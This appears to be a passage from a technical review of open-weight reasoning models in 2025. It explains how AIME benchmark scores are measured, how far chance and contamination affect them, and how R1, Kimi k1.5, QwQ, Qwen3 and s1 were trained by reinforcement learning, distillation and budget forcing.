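# Open-weight reasoning models and the spread of high AIME scores in 2025

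## How to read an AIME score

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for high-school students in the United States and a step towards the national mathematical olympiad. It has two 15-question papers each year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program can mark these answers, so developers of language models adopted the exam as a test, usually combining a year's two papers into one set of 30 questions.

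AIME scores jumped in late 2024. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o at 9.3% on AIME 2024 and OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%. The o1 figure comes from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to reach from mainland China. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives 74.6% from its own run of o1. Within a year, models that anyone can download had passed both o1 scores. On the 2025 exam, *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports 91.7% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 90.0% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4%.

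### The models and their vocabulary

o1 is a reasoning model: its developers trained it to write a long chain of working, the reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers count and price this output in tokens, units of text about as long as a short word or part of one. The computation a model spends while answering is its test-time compute, and for these models that mostly means the length of the trace.

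An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its parameters, the numbers set by training, are public. Its training data and code may stay private. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released the open-weight reasoning model R1 in January 2025. It trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, in which a model tries problems and earns a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. DeepSeek released several much smaller models alongside R1, made by distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher. It did this with supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to reproduce example answers. One of the students, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, has 32 billion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and several groups have since re-tested it.

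### Final answers only

An AIME mark depends only on the final number, so a model earns the same mark whether it finds a sound argument, tries cases or spots a pattern and guesses. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on AIME 2025 in tests by Balunovic and colleagues, but human graders gave it 38% for its proofs on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, even though the model had picked the best of 32 attempts at each problem. One grader who looked through the tested models' raw attempts estimated that their scores would have fallen below 10% without this selection. The olympiad is also far harder than the AIME, so the gap reflects difficulty as well as format, but a high AIME score is not evidence that a model can write a proof.

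### Single answers and majority votes

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness a reasoning model uses in its answers, and at zero the model always picks the most likely next token. Guo and colleagues found that a temperature of zero caused repetition in long reasoning traces and made scores less stable, so they used 0.6. They generated 64 answers to each AIME question, allowed up to 32,768 tokens for each, and reported the share that was correct as pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

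The same 64 answers yield a different score if they vote. In a majority vote, written cons@64 for 64 samples, the most frequent answer to each question is the one that counts. Suppose a model gets a question right in 40% of its attempts and scatters the other 60% over a dozen wrong numbers. Pass@1 credits it with 0.4 of a question and the vote with a whole one. (A vote can also hurt: if 20% of attempts are right and 30% agree on one wrong number, the credit drops from 0.2 to zero.)

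Majority voting can raise a small model's score substantially. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 7 billion parameters, has a pass@1 of 55.5% on AIME 2024 and a majority-vote score of 83.3%. The 32-billion-parameter version goes from 72.6% to the same 83.3%. Comparing the 7B model's majority-vote score with o1's 79.2% could suggest that the 7B model is better, but a single attempt by it fails almost half the time, and the vote uses 64 attempts per question. GPT-4o gains little from voting, going from 9.3% to 13.4%, because its most frequent answer is wrong on most questions.

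A third measure, pass@64, counts a question as solved if any of the 64 attempts is right. On AIME 2024, R1 has a pass@1 of 79.8%, a majority-vote score of 86.7% and a pass@64 of 90.0%.

### How much of a score is chance

With 30 questions, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model solves a share p of the questions in a single run, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/30), which is 9.1 points at 50% accuracy and 7.3 points at 80%.

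Two kinds of luck make up this error: which questions the examiners happened to set, and how the model's attempts happened to go. Write q for the model's chance of solving a given question. Over k runs, the variance of the average score is

Var(q)/30 + mean[q(1 − q)]/(30k).

Running the model on the exam more times reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from which questions happen to be on the exam. If the model either always solved or always failed each question, the choice of questions would account for all of the error.

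*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides measurements that allow an estimate of both parts. Zhu and colleagues ran R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 64 times on AIME 2024, and its scores ranged from 60.0% to 83.3%, with a mean of 71.8%. The standard deviation of those scores works out at 5.3 points, and averaging over 64 runs reduces it to 0.7. The formula gives a total of 8.2 points for a single run at this accuracy, which leaves about 6.2 for the choice of questions. When they repeated the 64-run procedure for four distilled models on two years' exams, the averages moved by at most 1.4 points. A 64-run average therefore measures precisely how a model does on these 30 questions, but only roughly how it would do on another 30 of the same kind. When two models take the same exam, part of the variation due to the choice of questions cancels, so a comparison on one exam is somewhat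 more reliable than either score alone.

Published margins of error can be too narrow if they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Balunovic and colleagues report a GPT-5 score of 55% ± 10.9 points on 20 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, with four attempts at each. That margin is consistent with a sample size of 80 separate answers. Using the 20 problems as the sample size would double it.

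Many claims for small models in early 2025 rested on far fewer than 64 runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with 20 random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the random sampling). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds on small mathematics benchmarks. The top of that range seems too high, since 30 independent answers should not give a standard deviation much above 9 points. Their table of ten-seed results gives a more plausible 3.3 to 7.7 points on AIME 2024 for R1's small distillations and the models built on them. The developers of the OpenRS models had reported gains of 10 to 15 points over the distilled model they started from, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain. They recommend at least ten runs.

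Larger models' scores also vary between runs. Across 50 runs on AIME 2025, Abdin and colleagues saw R1-Distill-Llama-70B range from 30% to 70% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 70% to 100%. Two averages of five runs each could still differ by 5 to 10 points.

Evaluation settings also affect the score. A low token limit cuts reasoning traces off before they reach an answer. Zhu and colleagues found differences of up to 3.9 points between versions of the AIME question set that handle the diagrams differently. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that moving a model to other hardware shifted its AIME 2024 score by as much as 8 points. They also found that s1.1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 22.2% under one evaluation program and 17.7% under another, but this comparison used three seeds, so chance may explain much of the difference.

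Different scores can honestly be reported for the same model on what looks like the same exam. On AIME 2025, Guo and colleagues give R1 75% and o1 80%, a five-point gap, while Abdin and colleagues give them 70.4% and 71.4%, which makes them nearly level. The higher figures are scores out of 15, apparently from the second of the year's two exams, and the lower ones are 50-run averages over all 30 questions.

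### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their solutions in a model's training data. The AIME 2024 questions and worked solutions have been online since early 2024, and the training data for R1's base model runs to July 2024. Guo and colleagues removed any text that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question or reference solution, which eliminated about six million texts in mathematics alone. They concede that this filter cannot catch paraphrases.

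A score can also rise without any leak. Abdin and colleagues saved many versions of their model Phi-4-reasoning-plus during training and kept the one with the best AIME 2024 score. Choosing a version this way partly selects for luck on those 30 questions. Balunovic and colleagues count this as contamination too.

One study tested for contamination by comparing each model's score on the 2024 exam with its score on the February 2025 exam. Because one year's exam may be harder, the researchers adjusted for difficulty using human results, treating scores that earned students the same rank in each year as equivalent. Most models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than this adjustment predicted. The same comparison on the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a harder and less famous contest, showed a much smaller discrepancy. This second check was needed because all fifty models took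 the same two AIME exams, so one unusual exam could have made their scores fall together. The adjustment assumes that what is hard for students is also hard for models.

The most extreme case was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, which scored nearly 60 points above expectation. That is hard to reconcile with the 50.0% that Guo and colleagues list for the same model on AIME 2024, since a score of 50 cannot be nearly 60 points too high. The model may still be an outlier, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

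Unadjusted scores show which models lost most between the two years:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Fall | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 74.6 | 71.4 | 3.2 | Abdin and colleagues |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 88.0 | 82.5 | 5.5 | Abdin and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 70.4 | 8.3 | Abdin and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 69.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 | Abdin and colleagues |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.8 | 56.6 | 15.2 | Zhu and colleagues |
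| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.4 | 40.0 | 14.4 | Zhu and colleagues |

The distilled models' scores fell about twice as much as R1's, or more. The 2024 exam scores support a claim that a distilled model is close to o1 much better than the 2025 scores do.

Tests that include older questions give similar results. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models' scores on 933 AIME questions from 1983 to 2024 with their scores on the 30 new ones. Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model without reasoning training, scored 40% on the older questions and 1% on the new ones. Reasoning models scored between 7 and 30 points lower on the new questions, with o1 dropping the least. Memorisation is a natural explanation for Llama's drop, though difficulty must account for some of the drops. When Abdin and colleagues broke scores down by year, most models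 did unusually badly on the 2025 exam, but also on the 1994 exam, which had been public for decades.

Memorization explains little of the leading models' high scores. R1, o1 and o3-mini all came out before February 2025, and all scored above 70% on that month's AIME. On HMMT, held the same month, o3-mini scored 67.5%, level with the top 1% of human entrants, while o1 scored 48.3%, R1 41.7% and GPT-4o below 10%. Balunovic and colleagues found 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online in similar form, but those were mostly the easier ones. They also found that models rank in much the same order on different competitions. Contamination seems to have inflated AIME 2024 scores more than it changed the models' ranking.

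A training method's gain on one year's AIME can disappear on another year's. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested LIMR, a reinforcement-learning recipe applied to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found that it raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 20.7% to 30.7%, while the score on AIME 2025 fell from 8.7% to 7.8%.

### Checking a reported score

- Which year's exam is it, and does the score cover 30 questions or only one paper of 15?
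- How many runs went into the average? Two single runs of one and the same model can easily differ by ten points.
- Is it pass@1 or a majority vote? If a vote, the fair comparison is another model's vote with the same number of samples.
- What was the token limit? R1's published scores allow 32,768 tokens per answer, and a rival with a lower limit took a different test.
- Could the model use tools? Many AIME counting problems give way to a short program that tries every case.
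- Did the model come out before or after the exam? AIME 2025 was a clean test for R1 and o1. For a model released late in 2025 it is as exposed as AIME 2024 was for them.

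## Training an open model to a high score

Developers used reinforcement learning and distillation to reach high AIME scores in 2025. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation and a base model that already solves some of the problems, but it doesn't require a stronger model to learn from. Distillation takes far less computation if the developer can get a stronger model's output. Both methods contributed to most of the well-known open models.

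### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning alone

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1, without showing it any worked examples. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to predict text. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, each training step went as follows:

1. The training program drew 32 questions from a collection of mathematics, coding, science and logic problems. The collection had 26,000 mathematics questions and no proofs, because a program cannot easily mark a proof.
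2. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, with the working inside one pair of tags and the final answer inside another.
3. A rule-based check gave an answer 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not. A smaller program checked that the model had used the tags, and this counted towards the reward too.
4. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compared the 16 rewards with each other and adjusted the model's parameters, making the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

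DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all of them use the tags properly, so that only correctness varies. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is right, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success on a hard question changes the model much more than a routine success on an easy one. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

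The update itself maximises, averaged over the answers,

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD.

Here ρ_i is the probability of answer i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range in one update. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β, set to 0.001, controls the size of the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a great deal over the run.

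An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares rewards with the predictions of a second network, usually about as large as the model, that estimates the final reward from a partial answer. Guo and colleagues argue that this prediction is especially hard for long reasoning traces, because later steps often overturn earlier ones. When they compared the two algorithms on competition problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO on its usual settings but came close after tuning. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it uses less compute and needs less tuning.

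R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and a majority vote over 16 samples raised it to 86.7%. Its traces also grew much longer, with more checking and backtracking. The word "wait" was almost absent early on and became common after about step 8,000. Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy the model learned without being taught it. But at step 8,200 they doubled the limit on answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped then, so some of the late improvement probably came from the higher limit.

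The base model also matters. DeepSeek's early attempts with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models produced no meaningful gain on AIME, as the answers got longer but became repetitive. The advantage formula suggests one reason weak models struggle. If a model solves a question 1% of the time, all 16 attempts fail in 85% of cases, and the model learns nothing from those cases.

A strong base model may also have learned some reasoning from other models' output. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages in their base model's training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether reinforcement learning works without that help, they applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in August 2024, before o1 came out. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, against 7.9% and 4.6% for Qwen's own instruction-tuned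 version. The method therefore works even on a 7-billion-parameter model trained without reasoning traces from o1, but the scores are far below 77.9%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct traces, rewritten in a more natural style with the help of human annotators and another model. This "cold start" made the output more readable, but the model scored only 59.0% on AIME 2024. A round of reinforcement learning, with an added reward for keeping to one language, raised the score to 74.0%.

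DeepSeek then used that model to write a much larger set of examples and fine-tuned the base model on them, which gave a score of 78.1%. A final round of reinforcement learning mixed reasoning problems with general requests, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%.

All this work added only 1.9 points to R1-Zero's AIME score, which is too little to mean much on 30 questions. On CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad, R1-Zero did better than R1, 88.1% to 78.8%. Plain reinforcement learning had already supplied most of the mathematical skill. The later stages made R1 a more useful assistant, raising the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of replies to everyday instructions, from 24.7% to 87.6%.

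### Kimi k1.5: long traces, then short ones

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in the same month. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) report a pass@1 of 77.5% on AIME 2024 in *Kimi k1.5*. They extended reinforcement learning to contexts of 128,000 tokens because they thought a longer context would give the model more room to plan, try an approach and backtrack. Like DeepSeek, they used neither a value network nor a separate model to grade each step of the working.

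Long traces are expensive, and models trained this way tend to write more than they need. Moonshot therefore added a length reward. Within a group of answers to the same question, it computed

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest).

A correct answer receives λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest answer in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer receives λ only when λ is negative, so a short wrong answer earns no bonus. Applying this length reward from the start can slow learning, so Moonshot first trained without it.

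Moonshot also tried several methods, which it calls "long2short", for transferring the skill to a model that gives short answers. One method averages the parameters of a long-answer model and a short-answer one. Another samples several answers to a question and fine-tunes on the shortest correct one. A third trains the model to prefer short correct answers to longer ones. The best results came from a second phase of reinforcement learning with the length penalty and a reduced maximum answer length. The short model scored 60.8% on AIME 2024 with about 3,300 tokens per answer, which is 16.7 points below the long version but far above GPT-4o's 9.3%.

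Du and colleagues published a method that other developers can copy, but they did not announce a release of k1.5's weights. Lists of open models that matched o1 in January 2025 should therefore include R1 but not k1.5.

### Distilling R1

DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the examples it had prepared for R1. The set contained 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in mathematics and 211,129 in coding. The mathematics examples averaged about 6,100 tokens. To make the reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question from the model it had after the first round of reinforcement learning, kept the correct ones, and threw out traces that mixed languages or were hard to read.

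Each student then trained on the whole set two or three times, learning to predict the next token throughout each example, with no reinforcement learning. This method provides much denser feedback than a reward, because the student gets a target for each of several thousand tokens, while the reward in reinforcement learning depends only on whether the final answer was right.

| Student's base model | AIME 2024, pass@1 |
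|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

The scores climb steeply up to 14 billion parameters and then level off. The choice of base matters as well, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama student did no better than a Qwen student less than half its size. The 32-billion-parameter student also came within 1.4 points of the 74.0% model that wrote its reasoning examples. On this exam, at least, it had little left to gain from copying that teacher. (As the comparison of the two years' exams showed, these students fell further than R1 on AIME 2025.)

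DeepSeek also trained Qwen2.5-32B by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, coding and science problems. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model of the same size. Guo and colleagues conclude that small models trained by large-scale reinforcement learning need enormous computing power and may still not match distillation. They add that going beyond existing models may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. They expected that adding reinforcement learning would substantially improve the distilled models, but left that work to others.

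### QwQ-32B: the same base, a higher score

Two months later Qwen released QwQ-32B, an open-weight model with the same Qwen2.5-32B base, and its scores made DeepSeek's conclusion look too pessimistic. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists QwQ-32B at 79.5% on AIME 2024 and 69.5% on AIME 2025, against 79.8% and 70.0% for R1. It lists the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B at 72.6% and 49.6%. Zhu and colleagues measured a higher 56.6% for the distilled model on the 2025 exam, still well below QwQ-32B's score.

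In March 2025, Qwen described training a model with two stages of reinforcement learning after a cold start. The first stage covered only mathematics and coding. A checker compared the model's final answers with reference answers, and a server ran its code against tests. The second stage was shorter and covered general skills such as following instructions, using a reward model as well as rule-based checks. Qwen reported that this second stage did not significantly harm performance in mathematics or coding.

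This does not directly contradict DeepSeek's experiment, because QwQ-32B used a cold start and DeepSeek's experiment did not. Qwen's model card lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Qwen did not disclose how many examples the fine-tuning used, who or what wrote them, which problems the model practised on, or how much computation the training took. If a stronger model wrote the cold-start traces, part of QwQ-32B's score comes from distillation. The result shows that a 32-billion-parameter model can reach R1's level with training that includes reinforcement learning, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the score came from reinforcement learning.

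### Qwen3: both routes in one family

Qwen openly used both routes in Qwen3, a family of eight open-weight models. It trained the two flagship models, which have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters, in four stages.

The first stage was a cold start. Qwen dropped questions that were hard to check and questions that an older model could answer without reasoning. QwQ-32B wrote candidate solutions to the rest, and Qwen filtered out wrong answers, repetition and apparent guesses. Qwen kept this stage small so that the model could still develop its own strategies.

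Qwen then trained its 235-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning with GRPO on only 3,995 problems. The problems had to be as hard as possible while still being learnable, which fits GRPO, since a model trained this way learns nothing from a question it always fails. The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps. R1-Zero needed 10,400 steps, but it started at 15.6%. Qwen's model had already learned from QwQ-32B's traces, and its original training had included about 5 trillion tokens with extra science, coding, reasoning and synthetic text. Qwen also used large batches but does not give their size, so the number of steps is a poor measure of the computation used.

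The third stage taught the model to answer either with a reasoning trace or without one. The fourth applied reinforcement learning to more than 20 kinds of general task. Qwen3-32B's score on AIME 2024 fell from 83.8% after the second stage to 81.9% after the third and 81.4% after the fourth. Yang and colleagues suspect that the wider range of tasks weakened the model on hard problems, and say they accepted this to make the model more versatile.

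Because a single model has both modes, comparing their scores directly measures how much the reasoning trace contributes. The 235-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on AIME 2024 and 81.5% on AIME 2025 with its trace, and 40.1% and 24.7% without it.

Users can also choose a level of thinking between the two modes by setting a thinking budget. When the trace reaches the chosen number of tokens, the software stops it and inserts a sentence saying that time is limited and the model must answer now. The model then answers from the working it has so far. Qwen had not trained it to answer from unfinished working; it gained this ability as a by-product of learning both modes. Scores on the mathematics, coding and science tests rose smoothly as the budget grew.

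Qwen trained its six smaller models by distillation, in two phases. The first phase, which closely resembles DeepSeek's distillation, is called off-policy because the training text comes from a different model. A student trained only this way learns from the teacher's good reasoning but never learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

The second phase, on-policy distillation, addresses that problem by having the student write its own answers. At each token, the teacher (Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter model) gives its probabilities for what should come next, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student still gets guidance at every token, but now on its own working.

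| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Distillation | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Distillation | 48.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 73.8 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 76.0 | 67.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | Distillation | 79.3 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Distillation | 80.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Four stages | 81.4 | 72.9 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Four stages | 85.7 | 81.5 |

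(In the names of the last 30- and 235-billion-parameter models, A3B and A22B mean that 3 and 22 billion parameters are active for each token.)

The 4-billion-parameter model scores higher on AIME 2025 than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, whichever of the student's two measured scores is used. Better distillation is only part of the reason, since the Qwen3 base models were also much stronger than the Qwen2.5 ones. The AIME 2025 questions had also been public for some weeks before Qwen3 came out, whereas DeepSeek released its students before the exam.

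### Which route pays at 8 billion parameters

Qwen ran one experiment that separates the effect of the training method from that of the base model. It took an 8-billion-parameter model that had finished off-policy distillation and trained it further on mathematics and coding problems in two ways, starting from the same model each time. The figures in brackets are pass@64.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPU hours |
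|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0 (90.0) | 42.8 (83.3) | – |
| + reinforcement learning | 67.6 (90.0) | 55.5 (83.3) | 17,920 |
| + on-policy distillation | 74.4 (93.3) | 65.5 (86.7) | 1,800 |

Reinforcement learning added about 13 points on each exam, which supports DeepSeek's expectation that distilled models had more to gain from it. On-policy distillation added 19 and 23 points with a tenth of the GPU hours, so it was the better choice for this model, given a good teacher. That figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher, however, and Qwen had trained its teachers with reinforcement learning. A company with no stronger model to copy has to train one first.

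Reinforcement learning left the pass@64 scores unchanged, so it seems to have made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. On-policy distillation raised them, which Yang and colleagues read as a sign that the student could solve a wider range of questions. But the rise was one question out of 30 on each exam (3.3 and 3.4 points), which is much weaker evidence than the gap in pass@1.

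On-policy distillation also requires more access to the teacher model. DeepSeek's method uses only the teacher's finished text, so a developer could apply it to any model whose full reasoning is visible. Qwen's method requires the teacher's probabilities for tokens that the student chose, which anyone who has downloaded an open-weight teacher can compute.

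## Training with 1,000 examples: s1 and budget forcing

DeepSeek trained each of its distilled models on about 800,000 examples. In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues at Stanford University, the University of Washington and other institutions reported in *s1* that 1,000 examples could produce much of the same improvement in a 32-billion-parameter model. They also introduced budget forcing, which shortens or prolongs a model's reasoning trace while it answers. They published the model, its training data and their code.

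### Choosing the examples

The group started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. About half came from NuminaMATH, a collection of mathematics problems from websites. The rest included olympiad problems, AIME questions from 1983 to 2021, standardised tests and 182 questions from Stanford's doctoral qualifying exams in probability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question. The group then narrowed the set:

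1. **Quality.** Removing failed requests to Gemini left 54,116 examples, and removing badly formatted ones, such as questions that refer to missing images, left 51,581. The group took 384 of these straight into the final set because it trusted their sources.
2. **Difficulty.** Two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, attempted every question, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the attempts. Removing every question that either model solved left 24,496.
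3. **Diversity.** Claude sorted the questions by subject. A program then repeatedly picked a subject at random and drew a question from it, favouring long traces, until the set held 1,000 examples from 50 subjects.

Claude graded only 53.6% of the traces in this set, s1K, as correct. The s1 researchers kept the others because they wanted examples of a reasoning process, even if the answer was wrong. DeepSeek and Qwen, by contrast, filtered out wrong answers. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026), one of the s1 researchers, argues from the result that fine-tuning on such data teaches patterns of reasoning rather than answers. However, none of the selections the group compared kept only correct traces, so the comparison can't show how much the incorrect ones hurt performance.

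The group fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on s1K for 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about 7 GPU hours. That figure excludes the compute used to generate the Gemini traces, filter the data and train the base model.

### How budget forcing works

A reasoning model writes a special marker at the end of its trace and then gives its answer. Budget forcing uses this marker to control the trace's length without changing the model's parameters. To shorten a trace, it inserts the marker at a token limit, much like Qwen3's later thinking budget. To lengthen one, it blocks the marker and adds the word "Wait" instead, so the model continues reasoning.

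Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate budget forcing with the question of how many r's are in "raspberry". The model's trace arrives at 2 and is about to end. The program blocks the end-of-thinking marker and adds "Wait", after which the model rereads the question, goes through the word again and answers 3. But the program doesn't check whether the answer is wrong before adding "Wait". It would do the same after a correct answer, which the model might then abandon.

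The group compared budget forcing with other ways of controlling length, using several runs of each method at different lengths and three measures:

- **Control** is the share of runs in which the number of tokens stayed within the requested range.
- **Scaling** is the average slope of accuracy against length. If f(a) is the accuracy with a tokens, it is the mean of (f(b) − f(a))/(b − a) over all pairs of runs in which b is larger than a.
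- **Performance** is the best accuracy in any of the runs.

| Method, on AIME 2024 | Control | Scaling | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget forcing | 100% | 15 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 40% | −24 | 40.0% |
| Token limit in the prompt, with forcing | 100% | 13 | 40.0% |
| Step limit in the prompt | 60% | 3 | 36.7% |
| Step limit in the prompt, with forcing | 100% | 6 | 36.7% |
| Prompt asking for short or long thinking | 50% | 25 | 36.7% |
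| Resampling until the trace is short enough | 100% | −35 | 40.0% |

Token limits in the prompt failed because the model could not count its tokens reliably, even after training to do so. When the number of steps was limited instead, the model wrote longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. Asking the model to think longer produced the steepest rise in accuracy per added thinking token, but that figure comes from only two runs.

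The group also tried resampling, generating answers repeatedly until each trace fitted under a token limit. The tightest limit, 3,500 tokens, took an average of 655 tries per answer. Surprisingly, accuracy fell as the limit rose. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that short traces tend to come from attempts that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking. A long trace can therefore be a sign of mistakes even if extra tokens would help on a given attempt.

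### Results in questions solved

On AIME 2024, the base model solved 8 of the 30 questions. Fine-tuning it to produce s1 raised the score to 15, and adding budget forcing raised it to 17.

| Model | Reasoning examples | AIME 2024 | Questions of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (base model) | – | 26.7% | 8 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 | 43.3% | 13 |
| o1-preview | undisclosed | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | undisclosed | 50.0% | 15 |
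| s1 without forcing | 1,000 | 50.0% | 15 |
| s1 with forcing | 1,000 | 56.7% | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | undisclosed | 60.0% | 18 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 | 72.6% | 21.8 |

The group advertised s1 as beating o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. That is the relative difference between scores of 56.7% and 44.6%. The absolute gap is 12.1 percentage points, or between three and four questions. o1-preview was also an early, weaker version of o1, which the group lists at 74.4%. The label "QwQ-32B" in the s1 tables can also mislead, because it refers to the preview from November 2024, not the much stronger model that Qwen released under that name in March 2025.

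Two extra correct answers on a 30-question exam could easily be chance. The 56.7% is also the best result from several forcing settings, chosen on the same exam. Blocking the end marker twice and adding "Wait" gave 53.3%, or 16 correct answers. Adding "Hmm", "Alternatively" or nothing instead gave 15, the same as no forcing, so the evidence that "Wait" works better is a single extra correct answer.

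On AIME 2025, forcing raised s1's score from 8 questions (26.7%) to 11 (36.7%). Across both exams, the total rose from 23 to 28 of 60, which makes it more believable that forcing gives a small real gain. The group also trained s1.1 on the same 1,000 questions, with traces from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini. Without forcing, s1.1 solved 15 of the AIME 2025 questions (50.0%), so changing the teacher added seven questions, compared with three from forcing s1. Forcing did not improve s1.1's score on that exam, probably because R1's traces already contain plenty of rechecking, so a model trained on them rechecks its work without being prompted.

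How close s1 comes to DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student depends on which score is used for the student. The s1 paper gives 72.6% in its main results, a figure from DeepSeek, and 58.3% in an appendix. The lower score would put s1 almost level with the student, but the 64-run average from Zhu and colleagues supports the higher one. On AIME 2025, their average for the student is about 17 correct answers, only about two more than s1.1.

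Yang reports that changes in batch size or in how the software divides the model among processors can alter a score even at a temperature of zero. Two traces may match for thousands of tokens, differ at one, and end in different answers.

### Did the selection matter?

To test their filters, Muennighoff and colleagues trained the same base model on other selections from the 59,029 examples. They estimated 95% confidence intervals for the difference from s1K by repeatedly resampling the test questions. On AIME 2024 the intervals convert to whole questions:

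| Training set | Questions solved | Difference from s1K, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| s1K | 15 | – |
| 1,000 at random | 11 | −8 to −1 |
| 1,000 spread evenly over subjects | 8 | −12 to −3 |
| 1,000 with the longest traces | 10 | −11 to 0 |
| All 59,029 | 16 | −4 to +6 |

The intervals support the claim that s1K beats the random set and the evenly spread one on this exam. The comparison with the longest traces is borderline, since the interval reaches zero. It is unclear whether the full set is better or worse than s1K, because training on it could lead to anywhere from four fewer correct answers to six more. Training on the full set took 394 GPU hours, 56 times as many as training on s1K.

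On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, all of the intervals include zero, and the model trained on the longest traces scored two points higher than the one trained on s1K. The claim that random selection does much worse across all the tests is therefore too strong. Resampling the questions does not measure how much the scores would have changed with a second training run or another random draw of 1,000 examples.

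After fine-tuning on the evenly spread set, the model solved 8 questions, the same number as the base model. The benefit of fine-tuning on 1,000 traces therefore depends on which traces are chosen.

### Does fine-tuning activate an existing skill?

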